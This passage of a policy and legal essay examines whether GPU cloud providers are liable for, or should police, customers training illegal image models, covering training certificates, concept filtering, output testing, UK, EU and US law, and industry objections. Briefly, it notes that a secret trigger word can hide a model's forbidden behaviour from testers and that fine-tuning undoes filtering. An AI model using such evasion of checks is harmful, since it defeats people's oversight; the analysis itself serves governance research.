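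Large datasets caused a problem in the second step because training software picks records in random order, and an ordinary hash depends on the order. The researchers used a multiset hash, which combines the records' hashes much as addition combines numbers, so the result is the same in any order. The whole system added less than 11% overhead to common operations.

A certificate like this can show that a model was trained on the dataset with a particular hash, but someone must have examined that dataset to know whether it is lawful. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) similarly uses a proof to show which data the run used, and relies on records of where data came from to show which datasets were eligible. One possible improvement is to run the hash-matching program inside the protected machine. It could compare every picture with a list of known CSAM and sign a statement that it found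 no match, and the provider would learn nothing else about the data. This seems technically possible, since PAL*M can already certify statistics about a dataset, but it would still have the weaknesses of hash matching.

The security depends on who might cheat. Chantasantitam and colleagues do not analyse physical attacks, and Nvidia does not promise protection against sophisticated tampering. That is a serious gap when the company under inspection trains in its own data centre, where it has physical access to the chips. A cloud rental is safer in this respect, since the customer never touches the machine and the provider usually has no reason to help the customer cheat.

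The largest runs remain hard to certify. In April 2026, Ansari rated this use of trusted hardware as still needing research, partly because confidential computing on GPUs did not yet work across several chips. The Blackwell machines can now do this, but securely linking a few GPUs is still far from certifying a run on 20,000. Older chips have no confidential mode. For those, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes having an ordinary GPU do the heavy arithmetic while a protected program on the main processor repeats a random sample of it to check the results. That system certifies that training protected individuals' privacy, but a similar arrangement might certify other properties.

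Certificates are most likely to help an honest company that wants to show a regulator what it did. A person making an illegal model will not ask for one. A certificate also covers only the exact weights the training run produced. If someone downloads the model and fine-tunes it, the result is uncertified and may behave very differently.

### A model trained only on lawful pictures

An image model can combine things it has only seen separately, which is how it can draw an astronaut riding a horse. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that a model trained on ordinary photographs of children and lawful pornography of adults may therefore be able to produce abuse images, even if the customer's training data contains no CSAM.

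Checking each picture separately would not reveal the danger. Hash matching would find nothing, because none of the pictures is on a list of known illegal images. A classifier for illegal images would correctly pass each one. A genuine certificate of the training data would describe a lawful dataset. A reviewer might worry about the combination, but large web collections often contain both kinds of picture, and most people who train on them have no criminal purpose.

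Developers can try to prevent the problem by removing all pictures of children, or all sexual ones, from the training data. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automatic methods for finding pictures of children. The best found 94% of them, which would leave millions in a dataset of billions. For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers tested the resulting models with a harmless substitute for abuse images, pictures of a child wearing glasses. They found that filtering made these pictures harder to generate but still not very hard, and that fine-tuning undid most of the benefit.

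Fine-tuning undid even perfect filtering. The researchers used an image model trained before a certain Pokémon character existed, so its training data could not have included the character. They could not get the model to draw the character by describing it in words, but after a small fine-tune, it drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. Inspecting the original dataset would not have revealed that the fine-tuned model could do this.

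Testing the finished model could reveal what the data did not, because the test looks at the outputs. The number of tests matters. If a model produces forbidden output in response to a share r of suitable prompts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent tests is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, a tester needs 299 tests if r is 1 in 100, and 2,995 if r is 1 in 1,000. At five seconds a picture, the larger number takes a little over four hours on one GPU. This assumes the tester has chosen the right sort of prompts. If the model responds only to a secret trigger word, r is zero for everyone who doesn't know the word, so no number of tests will help.

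Testing can also be illegal, since making an abuse image is a crime in many countries even when the aim is to check a model. Britain's new Act allows the government to authorise testers for this reason. Testers without that authorisation could use harmless substitutes, as Creţu and colleagues did, but showing that a model can put glasses on a child in an image does not show that it can produce illegal images.

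A positive result also would not prove the purpose that the British offence requires, since a developer may have built a dangerous model by accident. It would be stronger evidence under the EU ban's foreseeability test.

The provider can run such tests only where it has a copy of the model, as in a managed service. If the customer trained the model on a plain GPU instance, the first outsider able to test it may be the operator of the site where the customer uploads it.

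## When a provider is liable for a customer's training

A provider that unknowingly rents a GPU to someone making an illegal model has usually broken no law. Under British, EU and American rules, its liability mostly depends on what it knows about the customer's files and what it does once it finds out. The rules give the provider little legal reason to check those files. Legislators wrote many of the rules with websites and file storage in mind, so it is not always clear whether they cover a machine on which a customer trains a model.

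### Knowledge, suspicion and deliberate ignorance

Many countries have a hosting exemption, which protects a provider from liability for illegal material that its customers store. A provider that learns of such material keeps the protection only by promptly removing it or blocking access to it. The idea spread around 2000, when web hosts already held far more pages than their staff could read. If a provider loses the exemption, a prosecutor still has to prove a crime, and a victim who sues still has to prove a legal wrong.

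A provider has actual knowledge if, for example, its staff read a message from an analyst at a child-protection hotline containing the name of a model file on a customer's disk and evidence that the model makes abuse images.

Cause to suspect is a lower standard than knowledge. Suppose two strangers write to say that a customer sells "undress" models, and the invoices show the customer rents GPUs every night. The provider doesn't know the claim is true, but a reasonable person with the same information would suspect it. In *R v Lane and Letts* (2018), a case about sending money to a suspected terrorist, the UK Supreme Court held that a defendant can have "reasonable cause to suspect" something without actually suspecting it. The test depends on the information the defendant had, so a provider that collects less information has less cause to suspect.

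Deliberate ignorance means avoiding the truth on purpose. For example, an engineer repairing a machine might notice an alarming folder name, and a manager might tell the engineer to close the ticket without opening the folder. Courts often treat this as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must have believed a fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. English criminal courts similarly allow a jury to infer knowledge when somebody deliberately ignores the obvious.

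A general policy of not scanning customers' disks probably doesn't meet that test. The provider may be almost certain that some of its customers are criminals, but it isn't avoiding a specific fact about any one of them.

Companies know things only through their staff, which complicates all three standards. According to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026 intimate image abuse and AI risks*, a company can be liable under the new British Act when a senior manager commits an offence within the scope of their authority, a rule that previously covered only certain economic crimes. If a junior employee ignores a hotline's email, lawyers could dispute whether the company knew, because the employee is not a senior manager.

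### The British exemptions, phrase by phrase

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has nearly identical exemptions for the abuse-image generators in section 72 and the nudification tools in section 99. They protect internet companies that provide access to a network, transmit users' information, or make temporary copies to speed up transmission. The exemption most relevant to a cloud provider is for storage, and each of its phrases matters:

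- An "internet service provider" includes anyone who provides a service over the internet, so a company that rents out GPUs online qualifies.
- The protected act is "storing information". The exemption doesn't mention running programs or renting out processors.
- The information must be "provided by a user", and the definition of a user includes an ordinary cloud customer.
- The user must not be acting under the provider's "authority or control". An independent customer meets this condition, but an employee or contractor of the provider may not.
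- The provider must not have known that the information was or contained a generator "when the information was provided".
- Once it knows, it must have "promptly removed the information or disabled access to it". The Act sets no number of hours or days.

All of this is straightforward when a customer uploads a finished model to a storage account, but two difficulties arise when the customer trains the model on a rented machine.

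The first question is whether renting out processing counts as storing. On a narrow reading it does not, because storing means keeping information, and a GPU changes it. Parliament listed several protected activities and left out computation, and a court might hesitate to add to a list of exceptions to a serious crime. On a broad reading it does, because the provider keeps a machine available, and everything on it is the customer's information, held in memory or on a disk. The narrow reading would also exempt cloud companies for only the storage part of a product that they sell as a whole.

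The second difficulty is whether a customer "provided" a model that was created on the rented machine. On a narrow reading, the customer provided only a base model and some pictures, and the machine produced the rest. The exemption also depends on what the provider knew when the information was provided, which suggests that the information arrives from outside. On a broad reading, the customer provided the trained model too, because the customer's program wrote the file to the disk, just as a person provides the text of a letter typed into an online word processor.

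The broad reading is weaker for managed fine-tuning, where the provider's own software trains the model. A prosecutor could even argue that the provider helped adapt the model. A provider that rents out bare machines and doesn't see what customers run on them is therefore safer from liability than one that runs the training and could have checked it.

Neither question is resolved, and the Act does not define "storing" or "provided". Even on the broad reading, a provider that learns about a model halfway through training probably has to stop the machine to keep the exemption. Deleting one saved copy of the weights is not enough, because the training software will soon save another and the provider will already know what it is.

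### What a provider risks without the exemption

If the narrow reading is correct, the provider loses a shield, but prosecutors still have to show that it committed an offence. They might argue under section 72 that it possesses the model on its disk. The provider would then have a defence if it could prove that it neither knew nor had "cause to suspect" that the model was a generator. Because the shield and the defence use different standards, a provider that has good reason to suspect a customer, but no knowledge, is safe if it only stored the model and may be guilty if a court decides that it did more.

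Section 99 has no possession offence, so its exemption in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* mainly helps a host that lets the public download customers' files, because a prosecutor might call that supplying the model. Without the exemption, such a host could not defend itself on the ground that it had no cause to suspect. It could argue that no reasonable person would think it supplied the file for making non-consensual images, or try to prove that it took all reasonable steps to prevent them.

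A provider that keeps renting GPUs to a customer after learning that the training is criminal also risks prosecution for assisting it. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, it is an offence to do something capable of assisting a crime while believing that the crime will happen and that the act will assist it. A host that sets out to attract abusers faces a further offence. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes this offence as covering people who provide or maintain online services used to share abuse images or commit other child sexual abuse offences.

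### The House of Lords debate

On 2 March 2026 the House of Lords discussed what is now section 72, including a government proposal that the word "thing" should explicitly include a service. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, welcomed the proposal, saying that people who supply the infrastructure behind abuse-image generation now "cannot evade responsibility through technical loopholes" (Hansard, *Report (2nd Day)*).

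Under the Act, a service is a generator only if somebody made or adapted it for creating abuse images or facilitating their creation. A website that produces such images on request fits this description, and so would a GPU machine that a host had loaded with an illegal model before renting it out. An ordinary GPU instance does not, because the provider made it for general computing.

Lord Clement-Jones was also not speaking for the government. Under *Pepper v Hart* (1993), English courts may consult parliamentary debates when a statute is ambiguous, but they look for clear statements by the minister or another promoter of the bill. The minister, Lord Hanson, called the government's amendments "minor drafting changes" that did not alter the policy, and he did not mention cloud companies.

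Another of these amendments replaced "actual knowledge" with "knowing" in the hosting exemption. The government described this change as minor too. A prosecutor might still argue that the new wording makes it easier to treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, since English courts already interpret "knowing" that way for other crimes.

Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns for children's safety online, proposed a much broader duty. Any provider of an online service would have had to assess the risk that people would use the service to create abuse images or facilitate their creation. A provider that found a risk would have had two working days to report it and 14 days to agree on steps to reduce it. For services outside the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on harmful internet content, the penalty for failing to do so could have reached £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue,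 whichever was greater.

This wording could well have covered GPU rental, because every GPU cloud carries some risk of such use. Lord Hanson objected that the duty would duplicate existing regulation and create legal uncertainty. He instead offered a power to bring AI services such as chatbots under the Online Safety Act. Kidron replied that officials had told her the new power would cover only chatbots. The Lords rejected her amendment by 145 votes to 121.

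Britain requires some companies to report child abuse material to the National Crime Agency. According to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports under UK Online Safety Act*, the duty applies to certain user-to-user services, such as social networks, where people encounter what others have posted. A plain GPU instance probably doesn't count as such a service.

### The Digital Services Act

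The EU's Digital Services Act has governed online intermediaries since February 2024. Article 6 exempts a hosting provider from liability if it has no actual knowledge of illegal activity or content, or if it acts "expeditiously" once it does. In claims for damages, a provider also loses protection if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent and does not act.

Article 8 prohibits EU countries from imposing a general duty on intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. A court or authority can still order a provider to act against a particular item. For example, it could tell a cloud company to remove from one account a model that generates abuse images, but not to inspect every customer's training data.

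The exemption and the ban on monitoring duties clearly cover a customer's stored files, since the Act's preamble names cloud computing as an example of hosting. But the Act defines hosting as the storage of information "provided by, and at the request of" a customer, which creates the same two problems as the British text. The reference to cloud computing makes the EU version easier to interpret broadly. If a court still held that pure processing is not hosting, the provider's liability would depend on national law, and Article 8 might not stop a government from requiring the provider to monitor that part of the service.

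Hosting companies must also let anyone notify them of illegal content. A notice gives a provider actual knowledge if a diligent provider could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination. The notice should explain what is illegal and give its exact electronic location. This requirement works for a public web page, but a model on a rented disk has no public address.

A provider may also have nothing illegal to report while a customer is training a nudification system, because the EU ban on these systems appears not to cover training. But a training set that contains CSAM is already illegal. Article 18 requires a hosting company to inform the police or courts promptly if it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening somebody's life or safety, and the preamble gives child sexual abuse as an example.

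### American reporting duties and the Fourth Amendment

American law is clearer about processing. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, a provider that obtains actual knowledge of an apparent CSAM offence must report it to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible. The duty covers remote computing services, which another statute defines as "computer storage or processing services" offered to the public. A company that rents GPUs to the public therefore has this duty even if it stores nothing.

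Under the same section, a provider has no duty to monitor customers or search for illegal material. A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to make a required report can be fined up to $600,000 for a first failure, or up to $850,000 if it has at least 100 million monthly users. After reporting, a provider must preserve the material for a year. The duty to report is much less clear when the provider finds a model but no pictures. A LoRA file is not itself an image, so the provider would have to judge whether the file's name, its captions or the customer's messages indicate an apparent offence.

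The Stored Communications Act generally bars a company that stores or processes data for the public from disclosing the contents to anyone else, with exceptions for consent, reports to NCMEC and emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. The Act mostly restricts disclosing content, not looking at it. In most circumstances, it also bars providers from voluntarily giving customer records to the government. A provider that noticed an enormous training run could not send the billing records to a federal agency without a legal order or a specific exception.

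Congress could require cloud providers to scan customers' disks, but that might make prosecutions harder. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government but does not apply to a company that searches on its own initiative. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court held that private railways' drug tests counted as government searches when federal rules required or even just strongly encouraged them. If a statute required disk scans, a defendant could argue that the scan was a warrantless government search and ask the court to exclude the evidence.

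Courts have so far rejected this argument against the existing reporting duty, largely because providers choose whether to scan. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), however, a federal appeals court treated NCMEC as a government body or agent and held that it had conducted a search by opening email attachments that AOL had not viewed. Courts might uphold a mandatory scan as a reasonable regulatory search, but requiring one would put at risk cases that prosecutors can now win.

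A duty to report the size of a rental would face fewer constitutional problems. It concerns the provider's own business records, and in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) the Supreme Court upheld rules that required banks to report large domestic cash transactions. The government could learn about a very large training run, or a large rental to a foreign customer, without ordering anyone to open a customer's files.

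### Copyright after *Cox v. Sony*

Copyright owners may no longer be able to hold a provider liable merely because it knew what a customer was doing. In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a billion-dollar verdict against Cox, an internet company with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for the music industry sent Cox 163,148 notices about subscribers who were sharing music illegally. In that period, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

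The case concerned contributory liability, or responsibility for helping somebody else infringe copyright. Seven justices held that a company is liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the company actively encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it, meaning the service has no substantial lawful use. A company is not liable merely because it knew about infringement and failed to stop it.

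If a publisher tells a GPU provider that a customer is training a language model on pirated books and the provider does nothing, the provider is probably not contributorily liable, even if the customer is infringing copyright. GPUs have many lawful uses, and the provider did not encourage the piracy. A provider that advertised its service for training on pirated books would face a greater risk of liability. McGuireWoods' *SCOTUS Copyright Decision a Big Win for ISPs* lists cloud storage and hosting companies among the likely beneficiaries of the Supreme Court's Cox decision. AEI's *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision* adds that the protection applies even where a continuing relationship with customers might let a company monitor them.

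The lawsuits over OpenAI's training are the closest test of a cloud provider's liability. Authors allege that Microsoft contributed to infringement by building and maintaining a "bespoke" supercomputer on which OpenAI copied their books. In a brief of 4 September, Microsoft (2026) answered that it had tailored the machine to training language models, not to infringement, and that OpenAI could have used it to train on licensed or public-domain works. This is a strong argument under *Cox*. The plaintiffs' best reply may be that *Cox* concerned a service sold to the general public, whereas Microsoft built this machine for a single customer whose plans it knew well.

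A ruling in a related case left open whether a custom-built supercomputer can be tailored to infringement. In August 2026, Judge Sidney Stein refused to let the *New York Times* and a group of regional newspapers add new theories of contributory infringement against Microsoft. The newspapers had not shown good cause for the change "at this late stage", according to MLex's *US judge denies motion to amend contributory infringement claims against Microsoft* (2026).

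*Cox* also left vicarious liability untouched. A company is vicariously liable when it profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer, even if it doesn't know about the infringement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), an appeals court had cleared Cox of vicarious liability because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. GPU providers charge by the hour, so they earn more from a longer infringing run, though they would earn just as much from a lawful run of the same length. Their power to end a rental is some evidence of control. The authors were still pursuing vicarious liability in October, along with a claim that Microsoft itself passed copies of their books to OpenAI, according to PayAuthors' *Authors ask the court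 to deny Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

### The incentive not to look

Suppose two American hosts each run 10,000 jobs in a week, and in four of them customers are training on known CSAM. One host pays for scanning and finds two of the four. It has to make two reports, preserve the files and risk a large fine if it wilfully fails to report. The other host never scans, so it finds nothing and has no duty to report. It can also advertise that it gives customers more privacy.

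The laws differ in how far they correct this incentive:

| Law | Covers rented processing? | What discourages looking away |
|---|---|---|
| UK, section 72 | Offence: possibly; exemption: unclear | "Cause to suspect", outside the storage exemption |
| UK, section 99 | Offence: rarely; exemption: unclear | The "all reasonable steps" defence |
| EU Digital Services Act | Unclear, though stored files are covered | Outside notices; obvious facts in damages claims |
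| US, § 2258A | Yes | Very little |
| US copyright | Yes | Possible vicarious liability |

The British "all reasonable steps" defence looks like the best correction, because a defendant who made no effort to prevent abuse cannot use it. But only someone who has otherwise committed the offence, such as the operator of a nudification website, needs the defence. A general GPU provider rarely does, because it has seldom made or supplied a tool that the offence covers.

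European and American laws reduce a provider's legal risk when it looks for illegal content. Under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, a provider does not lose its liability exemption merely because it investigates voluntarily and in good faith. American law protects companies from most lawsuits over the CSAM reports they make. Neither covers the cost of scanning or excuses the provider from acting on what it finds.

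Copyright law has moved in the opposite direction. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 gives companies a safe harbour from liability for their users' infringement if they remove repeat infringers and meet other conditions. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result in *Cox* but not the majority's reasoning, warned that internet companies no longer have much reason to earn that protection. In her example, an internet company sells a connection to a customer who openly says that a more scrupulous rival cut him off for piracy, and the company faces no liability. A GPU host could likewise sell to a customer that AWS expelled for training on pirated books, and face no liability.

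Some evidence already suggests that incentives have changed. Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Cox' Pivot Moots Publishers' Discovery Ask, Court Says* (2026) reports that Google dropped its safe-harbour defence after *Cox* in a case about advertisements for counterfeit textbooks. A judge ruled that the publishers therefore no longer needed to see the copyright notices that others had sent Google. Dropping the defence was a litigation tactic and does not prove that Google polices copyright less. In *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, Perkins Coie expects most companies to keep following the safe-harbour rules as extra protection.

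Ignoring specific complaints can still be risky. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* describes a photographer who sent Twitter more than 100 notices and allegedly got no response. Shortly after *Cox*, a federal court in California let the claims proceed, reasoning that the company Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. The ruling helps only people who already know what to complain about. It also came at an early stage and is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's statement that knowledge and inaction are not enough for liability.

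The American export rule of November 2026 does more to discourage sellers from staying ignorant, because a chip seller that avoids asking about a data centre's customers may be treated as knowing the answer. The seller can ask where those customers are headquartered without seeing anyone's files, but a cloud provider can't identify an illegal fine-tune by asking an equally simple question.

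## Should providers be required to police training?

A government could end providers' incentive to stay ignorant by requiring them to police training, which means looking for and stopping customers' forbidden training runs. The case for this duty is good for very large runs and fairly good for large rentals to barred customers, although for those rentals the provider has to check the customer rather than the training. The case mostly fails for small illegal fine-tunes, because people can make them almost anywhere and a provider could find them only by reading many innocent customers' files.

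### The argument in five premises

The argument for a legal duty rests on five premises:

1. The harmful training needs rented GPUs.
2. The provider can find out about it.
3. The provider can stop it without harming many lawful customers.
4. The customer cannot easily train somewhere else.
5. A private company is a fit judge of what to stop, and the cost to privacy is acceptable.

The premises don't have to hold perfectly. A duty to police training could be worthwhile even if it caught only careless offenders, as long as it cost little and seldom hurt anyone else. It is much harder to defend if it is expensive and offenders can easily avoid it.

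### Four roles for a provider

Governments learn about the most advanced models mainly from the companies that build them, and those companies have commercial reasons to leave things out. Heim and colleagues argue that providers could be a second source. They point out that governments already use other private companies this way. Airlines, for example, have to keep security plans and passenger records, check passengers' identities, and deny boarding to some of them.

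Heim and colleagues propose four roles for providers. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 GPUs for three months to train a leading model:

- As a securer, the provider protects the building, the machines and the network, so that thieves cannot copy the model.
- As a record keeper, it stores the customer's identity and usage figures. If the model later causes harm, investigators can find out who trained it.
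- As a verifier, it actively checks what the customer has said. It might compare hardware readings with the declared work, or ask for proof that the developer has notified the government of the run.
- As an enforcer, it withholds computing power from a customer that breaks the rules. It can close the account, but it can also stop a single job or reduce the number of chips.

Heim and colleagues want to keep verification separate from enforcement. A provider that notices a false declaration can report it and let a regulator decide what to do. A regulator can also order a provider to stop a run because of something the police have found. This makes the fifth premise easier to accept, because the provider mostly measures and reports, and seldom has to judge.

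Supporters would address worries about cost and privacy by applying the scheme only to the few customers that use enough computing to train a frontier model. Nearly all of these customers are companies, and privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals. Providers could also keep most records to themselves and contact the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

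A harder problem is that some providers have invested in their customers: Microsoft in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic. A provider may therefore profit from a training run that it is supposed to check. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks on providers, a whistleblower scheme and possibly licences. These measures would help, but the government would need enough expert staff to police the providers as well.

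Shortly before the US executive order of October 2023, the technology blog Interconnected argued that who the customer is matters more than how much computing the customer uses. An American regulator would want to know if a terrorist group rented AI chips, even if it rented only a few. The big cloud providers already serve banks, so they have staff who are used to strict compliance rules.

### The industry's objections

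The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade association of mostly small and medium-sized internet companies, made the fullest case against such duties. It was responding to the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal for customer checks and reports on AI training.

The Coalition said that providers have no means of monitoring what customers run, and no staff who could judge whether a model is dangerous. The first claim now looks too strong for large customers. Billing records show the size of a rental, and classifiers that researchers tested in 2026 recognised training with about 98% accuracy. But the Coalition was right that providers would have trouble judging danger. The proposal asked them to report models with capabilities that could aid cyberattacks, and neither billing records nor hardware readings show what a model can do.

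As a fallback, the Coalition asked that providers be allowed to rely on a customer's own statement about its model. A dishonest customer could lie, so this would achieve little by itself. The statement would be more useful if the provider also had to check it against the readings and the size of the order.

Cost was another of the Coalition's main objections. The Commerce Department had estimated that checking a customer would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Coalition cited a 2022 survey from Fenergo, a company that sells software for these checks, in which banks put the cost of a review at $500 to $4,500. But a bank's review of a corporate client is probably more thorough than a GPU host's would be. One Coalition member thought that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a system.

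Even the highest of these figures would add little to the cost of a very large run. At $2 per GPU-hour, running 20,000 GPUs for ninety days costs about $86 million, so a $4,500 review would add roughly 0.005%. The objection is much stronger for small jobs. A 15-minute fine-tune costs about 25 cents, and the government's $39 estimate is 156 times that.

The Coalition also predicted that customers would move to foreign providers that ask fewer questions, and that people living under repressive governments would lose services they rely on for privacy. Both are good reasons not to require identification from everyone who rents a server. A developer that needs tens of thousands of linked GPUs, however, has fewer providers to choose from. Heim and colleagues suggest narrowing the choice further by selling advanced chips only to countries that supervise their providers. The American export rule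 of November 2026 applies similar pressure, since a data centre's access to chips can depend on whom it serves. Heim and colleagues warn that such pressure could damage the American chip industry, and that it works only while the United States and its partners lead in making advanced chips.

Finally, the Coalition said that nobody had shown that identity checks work. It quoted a 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security, which concluded that verifying foreign customers was unlikely to reduce abuse. Criminals could use stolen accounts or move abroad, and the market for false identities would grow. The committee was considering cyberattacks, which often need only a few machines for a short time. A stolen account is much less useful to somebody who wants 20,000 GPUs, because the provider's staff will negotiate with a customer of that size. The lack of evidence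 is still a fair criticism, and the November export rule is too new to have produced any.

The Coalition said that a criminal with a rented server is less dangerous than one with a computer at home, because the provider controls the server and can detect and prevent abuse. This argument helps the other side, since it supports the premise that providers can stop harmful training. But it is also a reason to be careful with strict rules for small customers, because an offender who buys a graphics card instead of renting one leaves no rental records for the police.

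Small providers also worry that new duties tend to protect large clouds from competition, because large clouds can afford compliance departments. Interconnected raises the same concern, even though it favours customer checks. Exempting small rentals would let a small host continue as before, but the host would have to pay for the checks once it wanted to compete for large customers.

### The civil-liberties objections

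In December 2022 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the American Civil Liberties Union and more than 50 other groups published Protect the Stack, a statement on the companies that keep the internet running, such as network operators, web hosts and payment processors. They said that, with rare exceptions, these companies should not police content and governments should not require them to. The statement is about online speech, but several of its objections also apply to policing AI training.

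Infrastructure companies have few ways to target specific violations. A social network can delete one post, while AWS, in the statement's example, can only deny service to a whole site or account. A GPU provider can be more precise when the customer is one person with one machine, because it can stop that machine. It cannot be precise when the customer is a company with thousands of users. OctoML had to drop Civitai completely, including the users who had done nothing wrong.

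Another problem is that the people affected often cannot appeal, because they have no contract with the company that cut them off. Someone who rents GPUs directly does have a contract, so a law could require the provider to give reasons, preserve the customer's files and answer an appeal within a fixed time. This would improve on Google Cloud's current system, where some customers have complained of waiting for weeks.

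The statement also warns that governments will try to use any system of control for other purposes. After Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attack, withdrew its services from a neo-Nazi site, it reported a sharp rise in requests from authoritarian governments to do the same to human rights organisations. A program that searches training data for abuse images could just as easily search for banned books. Narrow criminal definitions and court orders would limit such misuse in some countries, but a later government can change the law. Systems that only count chips and hours are safer because they collect no information about content.

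Mistakes may also harm unpopular groups most. The statement gives the example of Cloudflare, which cited American regulations when it denied service to a social network that hosted an Australian sex workers' collective. A provider that faced heavy fines for missing a nudification model might refuse anyone who trained on nude pictures, including makers of lawful pornography and developers of software that detects abuse.

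The EFF (2022) later refined its position, saying that content neutrality matters most for services with no realistic alternative. Its example was Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for harassment, which used free software to come back online soon after Cloudflare dropped it. The EFF therefore concluded that Cloudflare's service was not really infrastructure. It did not say how it would classify cloud computing.

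By this test, a single rented GPU is not essential infrastructure, because the customer can get another within minutes. Twenty thousand linked GPUs come much closer. Any duty to police training therefore faces a tension between the fourth and fifth premises. The easier it is for a customer to go elsewhere, the less harm a wrongful suspension does and the less a justified one achieves. If a suspension would stop the training, imposing it by mistake could ruin the company. That is a good reason to let a regulator or court make the final decision on very large runs, with a quick right of appeal.

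### Where else a customer could train

A small fine-tune needs only a gaming computer, and people who commission a custom model don't have to train anything themselves. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied 23,947 image models that their makers advertised for uses that model-sharing sites prohibit or restrict. One group of 668 models promoted a made-to-order service that had completed 914 commissions.

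Google and Meta train on hardware they own, so a duty to police rentals would not cover their training. Heim and colleagues say that the same rules should apply to a company's internal use of its data centres. But the company would then be reporting on itself, and a regulator would need inspectors or insiders to check its reports.

Even if a law covers almost the whole market, developers can easily avoid it for small jobs by using small hosts and marketplaces. If a country had a million GPUs for rent and its law covered the companies that owned 95% of them, the other 50,000 might belong to 100 small hosts with 500 each. Running day and night, those GPUs could complete 4.8 million 15-minute fine-tunes a day, at one GPU per job. But a developer that wanted 20,000 GPUs for a single run would have to rent every GPU from 40 of these hosts, and would attract attention long before it succeeded.

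Customers can also avoid restrictions by renting from hosts in other countries. A person in London can rent a GPU abroad as easily as at home, and British police can do little to a foreign host that ignores them. The American rule covers many foreign data centres through the chips they buy, but a barred customer can still rent from Chinese providers, use Chinese-made chips or buy smuggled ones. These are imperfect substitutes if Moonshot's forecast of much slower releases is right.

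Training can also be spread over the internet. Ordinary large runs need fast links because the chips exchange data at almost every step. In a newer method, each site trains its own copy of the model for perhaps a hundred steps before the sites combine their changes and continue. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used this method to train a model with 10 billion weights on about a trillion tokens, with machines on three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly 17,000 times fewer than the 10²⁷ used to train today's leading models.

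Later projects have trained models with tens of billions of weights. But even a model with 100 billion weights, trained on the same amount of text, would take 6 × 10²³ operations, less than 1/1,600 of what a leading model takes. Training over the internet therefore can't yet produce a frontier model in secret, but it could already help a barred customer train a useful smaller one. This kind of training often still uses rented GPUs, but the machines can come from many suppliers, as Prime Intellect's did, so each supplier sees only part of the run.

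### Payment processors and Civitai

A supplier has more influence over a site when it is hard to replace, as Civitai's experience shows. When OctoML dropped the site in 2023, Civitai found a possible new supplier within days. Card payment processors had far more influence over Civitai in 2025, because there are fewer of them and most online businesses cannot operate without them. The EFF had described payment processors as chokepoints for this reason.

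In April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content and made material depicting real people harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. Its card processor still left on 22 May, a day earlier than announced, according to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025). Civitai planned to take bank transfers and cryptocurrency in the meantime.

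The same week, Civitai banned all models and images of real people. Its announcement, *Policy Update* (2025), said the ban was a condition for continuing talks with new payment companies. Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, so payment processors may not have been the only cause. In October, Civitai (2025) relaunched a separate site that took credit cards and allowed only non-sexual content, while its main site continued to allow sexual images. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* describes similar pressure on Tensor.Art, another model-sharing site, which temporarily restricted pornographic and celebrity models.

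The processors changed what Civitai offered, but they could not recall the models that people had already downloaded. Users organised an archive before the ban took effect and moved more than 5,000 models of real people to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about a seventh of the 33,804 such models that *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), a survey of files on Civitai, counted there before the ban. Other copies are on private computers and smaller sites, but the ban probably made most of these models harder for a casual user to find.

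Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern after the rule change in April. The next day, a large batch of models from Civitai appeared on CivArchive, a model index with no published content rules. Across the eight sites in the study, about 12% of the models were still available after their original hosts had banned them. The number of new models on Civitai that met the study's definition hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

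This last comparison is weak evidence that the rules failed. The study's definition of a harmful model covers those that generate ordinary sexual images or copyrighted cartoon characters, many of which Civitai still allowed. The ban on depicting real people also came too late in May to have much effect on that month's total.

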